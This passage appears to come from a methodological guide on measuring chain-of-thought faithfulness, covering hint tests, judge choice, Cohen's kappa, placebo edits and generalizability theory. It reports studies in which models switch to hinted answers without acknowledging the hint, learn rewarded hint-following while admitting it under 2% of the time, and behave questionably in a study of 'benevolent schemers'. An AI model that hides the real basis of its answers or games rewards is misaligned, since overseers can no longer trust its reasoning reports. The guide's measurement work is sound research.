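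The pattern search's figures need more caution because they are inconsistent. Weighted by the number of traces, its rates average about 82% across the five hint types but about 74.5% across the 12 models, close to the reported 74.4%. The two averages should match because they cover the same traces. The pipeline's and Sonnet's figures pass this check, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

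### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Much of the disagreement arises because the pattern search detects only whether a trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the model relied on it. In a typical sycophancy trace, the model notes that a professor suggested B and then writes, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The pattern search labels this trace faithful, but Sonnet labels it unfaithful because it presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

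Young considers both readings defensible. The right one depends on the claim. For a claim about monitorability, a mention may be enough, because a reader who learns about the professor can investigate further. For a claim about faithfulness, Sonnet's label fits better if the hint did cause the switch, because the trace then gives a false account of how the model reached B.

However, Sonnet was sometimes more lenient. When one model wrote that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format", Sonnet counted this as an implicit reference to the metadata, which seems generous because the phrase could refer to almost anything. Readings like this explain why Sonnet's rate was higher for metadata but for no other hint type.

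Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues found may be an example, if the model followed the argument it wrote down. Such a trace is incomplete, but the omission doesn't show that the stated steps played no part in the answer.

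### Reading a kappa of 0.06

Young measures agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the judges agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned its labels at random, at its own overall rate. These are the counts for sycophancy hints:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
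|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The judges agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 traces, so pₒ is 0.565. The pipeline rated 97.2% of the traces faithful and Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful, which gives

pₑ = (0.972 × 0.539) + (0.028 × 0.461) = 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

The near-zero kappa reflects a difference in strictness between the judges, and there is little sign that either was labelling at random. The pipeline accepted all but 2 of the 1,097 traces that Sonnet accepted. A kappa this low normally suggests that two judges hardly agree beyond chance, but given how many traces each judge accepted here, it couldn't have been higher than 0.064.

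Kappa was much higher for metadata hints, at 0.36, but the disagreements went both ways. The pipeline alone accepted 151 traces and Sonnet alone accepted 297, so changing how strict one judge is wouldn't resolve them. Testers should publish the four counts as well as kappa, because readers can't tell the direction of the disagreement from kappa alone.

### What Young's study can't settle

Young varied the judge and kept the traces fixed, so the 13-point range between the pipeline and Sonnet comes entirely from differences in scoring. It doesn't measure how much the explanations would change if a tester reworded the prompt.

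The study also can't show which judge was right, because no person labelled the traces. The pipeline and Sonnet differed in more than their criteria. For example, Young cut each trace to 4,000 characters before giving it to the pipeline's panel, which could have removed some mentions of the hint. The models also answered at temperature zero with one fixed random seed, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Repeated sampling would reduce this problem.

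### Three figures for DeepSeek-R1

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known results from hint tests. Averaged across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In Young's data, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8% with the pipeline.

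Young's two figures describe the same 1,193 traces, so the 20-point difference between them comes from the judge. The 36-point difference between Chen and colleagues' figure and the lower of Young's has several possible causes, because the prompt, the version of DeepSeek-R1, the judge and the hints all differed. Chen and colleagues used both correct and incorrect hints, while Young used only incorrect ones. This could matter a lot, because in a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers, cited in *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

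Comparisons within one study are safer, as long as the judge stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average than faithful ones, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions. They also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard math and programming problems. Its faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%.

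In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they admitted it less than 2% of the time. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know whether the judge required models to say they had relied on the hint or only to mention it.

### Cutting the reasoning short

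Some metrics test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, usually by changing the reasoning and checking the answer again, so they don't require deciding what counts as a mention. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a chain of thought short and had the model answer from what remained. If this *early answer* matches the original, the model didn't need the rest of the text and may have settled on its answer before writing it. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Models depended heavily on the chain of thought for some tasks and not at all for others.

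Testing many cuts in every trace is expensive. To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues therefore used a cheaper substitute, which amounts to cutting the reasoning before its first word:

unfaithfulness = questions answered the same way with and without reasoning / all questions

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied this score to three families of open models. In the first version of their paper, they reported that it could fall by as much as 73 points if the answer options appeared in a different order in the two runs. (They changed which answer was A, B, C or D, and not whether the explanation came before the answer.)

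The drop was largest for small models that tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. In the paper's final tables, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters did about as well as guessing on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When the options stayed in the same order, it gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 98.8% of questions, which made its reasoning look almost entirely unfaithful. The figure fell to 23.8% when the order changed, because the same letter then stood for a different answer. This 75-point drop is slightly larger than the one in the first version's summary. The figure for Llama 2 models, which were more capable, changed by less than 20 points on every test.

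The final version of the paper no longer includes the 73-point claim in its summary. Bentham and colleagues point out that the comparison changed two things at once, the order of the options and the presence of reasoning. They instead divided the score by how often the model chose the same letter in two runs without reasoning, with the options shuffled in between:

normalised unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / share of questions with the same letter after shuffling

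A model that always chooses A scores 1, because that habit explains all of the agreement between its answers with and without reasoning. Suppose a better model gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions, but chooses the same letter after the options are shuffled on only 25%. It scores 80/25 = 3.2, so it looks much less faithful than the model that always chooses A.

The correction accounts for a model's habit of choosing one letter, but the normalised score rises closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This is partly arithmetic. Llama 2 70B answered 93% of questions on an easy science test correctly without reasoning and 91% with it, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 84% of them. Its reasoning would therefore have scored as highly unfaithful whatever the text contained. A high score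 can show that a model didn't need its reasoning to answer a question, but not whether that reasoning was false or sound.

After choosing how to change the reasoning, an evaluator must also choose how to measure the effect. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of the reasoning and measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls. One version of its metric keeps the later steps unchanged, and the other has the model regenerate them. The second version usually gives higher scores. In the first, if the last step is "12 + 30 = 42", for instance, the model can copy the 42 whatever the replaced step now contains.

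*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares languages with larger and smaller amounts of available text, still uses early answering and repeats its analysis with three different scores. Most, but not all, of the results agree. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with filler, the trend on knowledge questions was statistically significant only if they measured changes in log-probability. The choice of score can matter because a fall from 2% to 1% is a tenth the size of a fall from 90% to 80% in percentage points, but nearly six times as large in log-probability.

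*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports three metrics. The first is a hint test, and the second is a predictor test like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The third compares how much each concept in the question affects the answer with how often it appears as an influence in the explanation. A tester who reports only one of these should choose the one closest to the claim being made.

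### Was it the hint that changed the answer?

Even with a good judge, a hint test is unreliable if something other than the hint caused the model to switch its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who raised the problem of irrelevant edits, trace it to an assumption that earlier researchers had identified in such tests: that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower a model's performance. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that testers should treat sensitivity to the prompt as a separate source of variation.

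Many of the "unfaithful" switches may also have been second attempts that succeeded by chance. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) took problems that a model had got wrong and added a remark favouring the correct answer. If the model then gave that answer without mentioning the remark, the researchers labelled the trace a hint-induced switch. But when they asked again without the remark, a single new attempt solved 59% of these problems. The paper treats the label as a fact about the sampled trace and doesn't claim that the model couldn't have solved the problem unaided.

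*CRoS* (2026) reduces the risk by using wrong hints on questions that the model had answered correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, so a model that switches to a hinted wrong answer, such as 417, is unlikely to have reached it by chance. Multiple-choice tests don't have this protection, because a model that changes its answer for any reason has only a few other options.

For these tests, the irrelevant insertion suggested earlier can serve as a *placebo edit*. It should resemble the hint as closely as possible without favouring any option. If the hint is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", the placebo could be "A Stanford professor thinks the question is clear". For a metadata hint, the tester could keep the block of data but replace the answer with a question number. The placebo reveals changes caused by adding text of that kind, which repeated sampling of the original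 prompt would miss.

Suppose the hint makes a model switch to the hinted option on 40 of 200 questions, and the placebo makes it switch to the same option on 8. If the hint didn't prevent any of those 8 switches, it caused about 32 of the 40. If the judge finds that 20 of the 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the usual score is 20/40, or 50%. But the tester doesn't know which 8 switches would have happened anyway. If the traces for all 8 acknowledge the hint, the rate for the other 32 is 12/32, or 38%. If none of them do, it is 20/32, or 63%. The 50% score is therefore misleadingly exact, and the range of 38% to 63% is itself uncertain if the counts are small. Using more than one placebo would also show whether the result depends on a particular sentence.

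### Picking a judge and checking it

The judge's criterion should match the claim being tested. For a claim about monitorability, the judge can decide whether a reader would learn about the hint from the trace. For a claim about faithfulness, it should decide whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer. A tester can request both verdicts at once, with the supporting passage, so that a person can check the judge's reading. The judge should see the whole trace, or the tester should report where it was cut.

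A second judge with a different criterion is usually affordable. Young paid $48.99 for Sonnet to label all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent per trace.

Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, so people should label some of the traces too. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, used a pattern search to find explanations that referred to a hint, and the search's labels matched human judgments perfectly in spot checks. This is good evidence that the search can find references, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on the hint. Spot checks can also miss errors. A judge that makes no mistakes on 50 random traces could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

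It makes sense to draw the human-labeled sample separately from each hint type, since Young's judges behaved so differently across types. Two people should label each trace without seeing the judge's verdict. If they often disagree, the criterion probably needs rewriting before anyone concludes that the judge is at fault.

The human labels can then be used to correct the judge's rate:

corrected rate = (judge's rate − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

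The hit rate is the share of truly faithful traces that the judge labels faithful, and the false alarm rate is the share of unfaithful traces that it labels faithful. If a judge labels 70% of traces faithful, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the corrected figure is (70 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 67%. This correction works only if the human labelers and the judge used the same criterion.

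The tester can also check the judge on traces from the placebo runs. These contain no hint, so a judge that finds reliance on one has made a mistake. The tester should run the judge twice on the same traces to measure how often its verdict changes. The variance calculations in the next section use this rate. When comparing two models, or two versions of one model, the tester should use the same judge throughout, and relabel the old traces if the judge has changed.

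### Disclosing the judge

Young recommends that researchers describe the judge precisely, apply at least two, and report the range of results. A reader needs the following to interpret a faithfulness score:

- the judge's model version, full prompt and sampling settings, or the list of patterns if it was a program
- whether it counted mentions or reliance, with an example of a borderline trace
- whether it read the thinking, the visible answer or both, and whether any text was missing
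- the four counts for each pair of judges, and for the judge and the human labels, by hint type
- how many answers switched with the hint and how many with the placebo

The headline result should also name the judge. For DeepSeek-R1, it could read: "The model switched to a wrong hinted option in 1,193 answers. A pattern search backed by three models classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 94.8% of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, did so in 74.8%."

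## Working out how much variation each choice adds

A tester who rewords the prompt, samples several traces and tries more than one judge gets many faithfulness rates for the same model. It would help to know which choice moved the rate most, and how much the average might shift if someone repeated the test with other, equally sensible choices. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed *generalizability theory* for this kind of problem and set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

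### The theory in brief

Suppose a school marks a pupil's writing. The mark depends on the pupil, the essay topic, the examiner and the day. The school would have accepted other topics and examiners, so it wants to know how close this mark is to the average the pupil would get across all of them. In the theory, the pupil is the *object of measurement*, and the topic, examiner and day are *facets*.

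In a test of explanations, the object might be one model's faithfulness rate. The facets are then the test questions (called *items*), the prompt format, the exemplar set, the run and the judge.

The tester first runs a pilot, or *G-study*, trying several options for each facet in combination to estimate how much variance each facet adds. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the part that comes from one source is that source's *variance component*. The tester then does a *D-study*, which requires no new data, using the components to calculate the margin of error for untried designs and choose among them.

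Some components are *interactions*, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, if one judge is stricter than the others about short traces, and one format produces shorter traces, the gap between judges will be wider under that format.

### The variance of an average

Suppose every item runs under every combination of format and exemplar set, and every judge labels every trace. Without interactions, the variance of the average rate is

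variance of the mean = V_item / n_item + V_format / n_format + V_exemplar / n_exemplar + V_judge / n_judge + V_run / n_trace

where each V is a variance component, each n is the number of items, formats and so on in the test, and n_trace is the total number of traces. The full formula adds a term for each interaction and divides it by the product of the numbers involved. For item and judge, that term is V_item×judge / (n_item × n_judge).

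Adding items reduces the item and run terms and any interaction that involves items. It doesn't change the format, exemplar or judge terms, or the interactions among those three. If a test uses a single judge, all of V_judge remains in the result, whether the test has 40 items or 40,000.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are fictional, and all interactions are zero. A tester finds that a model's reasoning is faithful on 63% of 400 items, using one format, one exemplar set, one judge and one run per item. A pilot has given these components:

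| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.10 |
| Run | 0.12 |
| Format | 0.004 |
| Exemplar set | 0.003 |
| Judge | 0.005 |

The square root of a variance component is a standard deviation, so the faithfulness rate under a given format typically lies about 6 percentage points from the average over formats. The corresponding figure is about 5 points for exemplar sets and about 7 for judges. The judge component is realistic, since the overall rates from Young's three judges imply a component of about 0.004.

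Most testers would count only items and runs. The variance of the mean is then

(0.10 + 0.12) / 400 = 0.00055

and the 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.00055, or 4.6 points. Counting every source gives

0.00055 + 0.004 + 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.01255

and a margin of 22 points. The table compares some other designs.

| Design | Traces | 95% margin, all sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one format, one exemplar set, one judge | 400 | ±22 points |
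| 800 items, otherwise the same | 800 | ±22 points |
| 400 items, each under 4 formats and 3 exemplar sets, with 3 judges | 4,800 | ±12 points |
| 400 items spread evenly over the same 12 prompts, with 3 judges | 400 | ±13 points |

Doubling the number of items barely reduces the margin, which would still be 21.5 points with infinitely many items. Running every item under every prompt nearly halves the margin but takes twelve times as many traces. The last design achieves nearly as small a margin with far fewer traces, because it runs each item only once, under one of the 12 prompts. It estimates the components poorly, since each prompt gets only about 33 items, but it works well once a pilot has estimated them.

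The format, exemplar set and judge together make up 5% of the variance of a single label (0.012 out of 0.232). They make up 96% of the variance of an average over 400 items under one condition. Sources that seem negligible in individual traces can therefore account for nearly all the uncertainty in the final figure.

### Getting the components from a pilot

For a label with two values, such as faithful or unfaithful, the run component is half the rate at which repeated runs disagree. If two runs of the same item under the same condition get different labels 24% of the time, the component is 0.12.

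Some of that disagreement may come from the judge. If the judge changes its verdict on 4% of traces when relabeling them, 0.02 of the 0.12 comes from inconsistent scoring and the remaining 0.10 from differences between the traces.

The format component comes from comparing the formats' average faithfulness rates. Suppose the pilot runs 100 items twice under each of the 12 prompts, which gives 600 traces per format, and the four formats have rates of 55%, 61%, 66% and 70%. The variance of those rates is 0.0042. Run noise would produce a variance of 0.12/600, or 0.0002, even if the formats had no effect, so subtracting it leaves 0.004 for format. In practice, software estimates all the components together by fitting a *mixed model*, a regression that treats the effects of each facet as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's spread.

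The second run of each item is needed both to estimate the run component and to identify interactions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that a single trial per cell can't distinguish a real interaction from luck. If an item gets "faithful" under one format and "unfaithful" under another, the format may have changed how the model explains that item, or the two traces may have differed by chance.

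Each repeat also has to generate a new response. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) ran judges three times on the same material and initially got byte-identical responses in 99.8% of the repeated cells, because the service that relayed the requests was returning saved responses. The run component came out as zero, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

### Why rerunning a test is too reassuring

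Many testers check reliability by running one configuration several times, which can't show how much results vary between models or prompt wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 messages in which language learners ask a professor for more time. Three simulated models rate each message five times under each of four prompt wordings. For a given model and wording, the five runs agree closely, with a median of .93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

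The variance components tell a different story. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance that reflects real differences between the objects measured, once the tester leaves out effects that shift all of them equally:

coefficient = V_object / (V_object + V_error)

In Kishore's data, differences between messages have a component of 1.089. Prompts that rank the messages differently add 0.052, models that rank them differently add 0.154, particular pairings of prompt and model add 0.072, and run-to-run noise adds 0.108. For one rating from one model under one prompt, the coefficient is

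1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

A rerun uses the same prompt and model, so any effects specific to them repeat and look like signal. Moving those three components from the error to the signal gives 1.367/1.475, or 0.93, which matches the agreement between reruns.

Running one configuration five times raises the coefficient only from .74 to .78. Four calls raise it more when spread across four prompts with one model (.84) or two prompts with two models (.88). Kishore chose the components before generating the data, so these figures illustrate the calculation but aren't evidence of how much real prompts and models matter.

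Kishore also biased the simulated models to give longer messages higher marks than human raters did. None of the reliability or agreement statistics revealed this bias, and it made the coefficient look better because all the models ranked messages partly by length.

Hardy and Kim (2026) found something similar with real models in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had sixteen models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils went on to learn. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, so averaging over more prompts and models would have left most of it in place. The models also agreed with one another more than with expert raters.

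### Fixed and random facets

The right margin of error for the 63% result depends on what the tester wants to claim. A facet is *random* if the options tested represent others the tester would have accepted. It is *fixed*, and adds no error of its own, if the claim covers only the options tested.

| Claim about the 63% rate | Random facets | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| On these 400 items, with this prompt and judge | Run | ±3.4 points |
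| On items like these, with this prompt and judge | Item, run | ±4.6 points |
| On items like these, with any admissible prompt, according to this judge | Item, run, format, exemplar set | ±17 points |
| On items like these, with any admissible prompt and any acceptable judge | All five | ±22 points |

An operator with a single deployed prompt can reasonably quote 4.6 points of variation if it names the judge, but anyone who says that "the model is faithful 63% of the time" needs to quote the 22 points.

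Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate *benchmark accuracy*, or accuracy on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, or accuracy on all questions of that kind. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error.

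Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages did but rest on more assumptions about the data. Mixed models also separate the variance by source. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which language models averaged about 83%. On problems about simple tables, their results were fairly consistent across runs of the same question but much better on some questions than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, results varied more between runs and less between questions. Running each question more times would therefore help more on the fallacy problems, while adding questions would help more on the table problems.

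Rerunning the same questions can't directly measure how much the result depends on the choice of questions, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. The same goes for prompts and judges. A margin of error based only on reruns is therefore a lower limit for any claim about other questions, prompts or judges.

Treating prompts as random is an approximation, because nobody has a list of all admissible prompts to sample from. The tester, or another model, writes a handful, and these probably resemble one another more than prompts written by strangers would. A format component of 0.004 therefore describes the spread only among prompts produced in a certain way. Including it is still better than leaving the format out, which amounts to assuming a component of zero. Where the options are few and deliberately chosen, as judges often are, the tester can treat them as fixed and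 publish the result for each one.

### What real decompositions found

Published estimates of how much variation comes from the prompt differ widely. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed AILuminate, a benchmark in which judge models decide whether a response is safe. Three judges repeatedly labelled 141 saved responses from four models, using five versions of the judging instructions. A second analysis used the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, which need no judge.

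Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in common benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They paraphrased the questions and added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and personas. For each model, they then split the variance in whether answers were right into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question.

For *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times under each of ten prompts. They scored each list for both the originality and the number of its ideas.

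| Study | What it scored | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Judges' safety verdicts | Under 0.5% |
| Messing, MMLU | Correct answers | 2.7% |
| Romanou and colleagues | Correct answers | About half for most open models, over 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Haase and colleagues | Originality of ideas | 36% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas | 4% |

In the AILuminate analysis, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from instructions that affected the judges differently. When any one judge was dropped, the three judge-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, so no single judge explains the result. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work, though the finding that the benchmark's scores depend heavily on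 the judge is unfavorable to the benchmark.

### Why the shares disagree

These studies use the word "prompt" to mean different things. Messing's safety analysis kept the tested models' responses fixed and reworded the instructions to the judges, so all of its prompt and judge variation is variation in scoring. Romanou and colleagues reworded what the tested models read, which changed the answers. Judges could barely react to new instructions while the model reacts strongly to a new prompt, so different results from the two studies would not contradict each other. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) attributes 44% of variance to the prompt, but there the prompt is the user's question, which in a faithfulness test would be the item.

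The studies also calculate shares of different totals. Messing divides up the variance of an average, whereas Romanou and colleagues work with individual answers. In the invented example, the judge accounts for 2% of the variance of a single label but 40% of the variance of the average under one condition. In contrast, Messing found that run noise was large for single items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

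Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, and they call their prompt share an upper bound because it includes any run noise. That noise can inflate the share a lot. Applied to the invented model, with many formats but a single exemplar set and judge, their method would assign run noise and format a combined 0.124 out of 0.224, or 55%, even though format's real share would be under 2%.

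Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, so its prompt share probably reflects interactions between wording and question more than run noise. A change of wording makes the results worse on some questions and better on others. Many of these changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions, but they matter a great deal to an auditor who wants to rely on one particular trace.

The measured variation also depends on which prompts are admitted. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change, such as typos, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points. In Messing's MMLU analysis, a fifth prompt accidentally left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. If it had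 been included and the cut-off responses counted as wrong, the share of variation due to prompt choice would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

Haase and colleagues' results show that the share can change with what is measured, even when the prompts, models and texts are identical. Their prompts asked for ideas that were more creative, not more numerous, so it makes sense that the prompt affected originality much more than the count. Similarly, a new prompt might change which reasons a model cites in an explanation but hardly affect how often it expresses doubt.

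Applying "44% judge" or "half prompt" from one of these studies to a new test would therefore be a mistake. Messing recommends running a small pilot in the tester's own setup. For the safety benchmark, the pilot's variance estimates implied that using three judges with three sets of instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the usual cost. Using all five sets of instructions, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the usual cost.

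Messing also tested what happens when someone skips this step and relies on one judge model and one set of instructions. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, ordinary 95% intervals contained the average over all the judges and instructions only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, though their coverage was reasonable with 100. The additional matches narrowed the interval around the result from that one judge and set of instructions, not around the average the tester wanted to estimate.

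### Too few options to measure a spread

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of whether faithfulness depends on the model or the prompt, under the heading "Faithfulness is a model property, not a prompt property". The test measured how often a step in DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning was necessary for its answer, using 100 film reviews. Asking the model to justify each step changed the figure only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Asking it to go through the sentiment indicators one by one changed the figure from 11.9% to 20.6%, a larger change than the paper's own threshold for a robust result, and accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

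The heading claims too much, because each comparison has only two prompts. The variance between two values is half their squared difference, which gives a variance component of about 0.0001 for the first comparison and about 0.004 for the second, some 45 times as much. A tester who had tried only the first would have concluded that the prompt didn't matter. The paper's narrower conclusion, that neither prompt made the model depend on most of its reasoning steps, is better supported.

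Three or four options aren't much better. If the effects follow a bell curve and other noise is small, the 95% interval for a variance component depends on the number of options as follows:

| Options tried | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39 × estimate |
| 4 | 0.32 × estimate | 14 × estimate |
| 6 | 0.39 × estimate | 6.0 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.47 × estimate | 3.3 × estimate |

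The format component of 0.004 in the invented example came from four formats, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.06. The 22-point margin is therefore uncertain too. Raising the format component alone to 0.06 would push the margin above 50 points, and with a margin that wide around a rate of 63%, the test would have established very little.

Extra items don't help here either, since the problem is the number of formats. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that two experts have already confirmed are equivalent. The variance component will be too small if the paraphrases are nearly identical, and too large if some of them change the criteria. Good judges are harder to add than paraphrases. A tester with only three judges can treat them as fixed and limit the claim to those three.

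### Comparing two models

Many of these errors cancel when two models are compared. If a strict judge lowers every model's rate by 7 points, the difference between two models stays the same. In the invented example, where there are no interactions, the measured rates of two models tested on the same 400 items with the same prompt and judge would differ only by their true gap and run noise. The margin for the difference would be 4.8 points, compared with 22 points for each model's own rate.

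Real models and judges do interact. Anand collected 350,000 judgments of model responses and estimated how reliably a single judge could rank the systems that produced them. As the number of items grows, the coefficient approaches

V_system / (V_system + V_system×judge)

and can't go any higher. With nine judges in the analysis, this ceiling was 0.60 for MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. Leaving out three that nobody would now choose, or that the study had included only as a check, raised it to 0.80. The ceiling is therefore partly a result of which judges the tester regards as acceptable. Better instructions also helped. On the same MT-Bench tasks, replacing a generic scoring guide with the benchmark's own guide and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

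Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit for agents, which combine a model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts. Across nine benchmarks and a further collection of 13, rankings of complete agents had coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had coefficients of 0.15 to 0.84, and an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.10. Someone choosing an agent can rely on the higher coefficients because the scaffold can be treated as fixed, but those coefficients don't apply to claims about the underlying model.

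### What a study of explanations would need

All of these decompositions concern scores, such as whether an answer is correct or a response is safe. None divides the variation in a model's stated reasons among prompt, run and judge. Romanou and colleagues come close in one experiment. Altered questions led Claude Opus 4.5 to write chains of thought that GPT-5 rated as worse, but they decomposed only the correctness of answers. Messing's framework counts the variance from reasoning traces as part of the unexplained error.

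Researchers studying explanations would first have to turn them into something countable. For a model that chooses financial advisors, they could record which reasons each explanation cites, such as the client's age, wealth or risk tolerance. They should then break down the variation separately for each reason, because a model might cite age under every prompt but wealth under only a few, and a single score for how similar the explanations are would hide this.

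The study would also need to save the traces and have every judge label all of them. With 100 items, eight wordings, three exemplar sets and two runs, there would be 4,800 traces, and three judges would produce 14,400 labels. Differences between wordings will be harder to interpret than differences between judges, because a judge may miss reasons in a terse trace that it would detect in a longer one. People could label some traces from each wording to check whether the judge's accuracy changes with the style of the text.

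In hint tests, as in comparisons between models, each wording also has its own set of questions on which the answer switched to the hinted option, so some of the apparent effect of the wording may come from differences between the questions. Mixed models can handle gaps that occur at random. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings, no component changed by more than .001. But questions don't drop out of a hint test at random, since the model may also be more likely to mention a hint that is strong enough to change its answer.

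If the model switched its answer under every wording on too few questions, the researchers could instead score every run on whether the model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. They could compute this score for all 100 questions under all eight wordings, so the design would stay complete. But the score combines how often the hint changes the answer with how often the reasoning leaves the hint out. The researchers would need to decompose the switching rate separately to see which of these the wording had changed.

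## Reaching a verdict in an audit

Auditors often want to know why a model acted as it did, and its reasoning can seem to explain this. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes models whose questionable behaviour seemed to come from good motives. The reasoning of one, GLM-5.3, included the concern that "dishonest hacks could poison training data".

A quoted explanation shows that the model can give that reason in that situation. An auditor has to try other conditions before saying that the model usually gives it. The auditor also has to show that the reason affects what the model does before calling it the model's motive.

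An auditor who finds that a trace doesn't support its answer shouldn't assume that the model was hiding its real reason. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. The models had no incentive to conceal anything, and all the worked solutions in their training data were valid. On the hardest test problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers still came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had no errors of format or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

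### One sighting and many clean conditions

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a hiring model ever rejects candidates because they might take maternity leave. A single reasoning trace that gives this reason shows that it can happen, no matter how many other traces don't mention it. Finding no such trace under one elicitation condition shows much less, because the reason may appear under another.

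Let q be the share of admissible conditions under which the reason surfaces. If the auditor picks n conditions independently and at random, then

chance of missing the reason = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each condition independently has a 20% chance of revealing the reason, one condition misses it 80% of the time, and ten conditions all miss it 11% of the time. The auditor needs 14 conditions to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

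The same formula gives an upper limit on q after a clean search. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value for which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − q) ≈ −3, and since log(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small,

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

With thirty clean conditions, the upper limit is therefore about 10%, and with a hundred it is about 3%. With ten, the shortcut gives 30%, but the exact figure is 26%.

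This limit applies only if the auditor chose the conditions at random. Auditors more often pick the conditions they think are most likely to bring out the reason. That is a better way to find the reason, but there is then no simple numerical limit to attach to a clean result.

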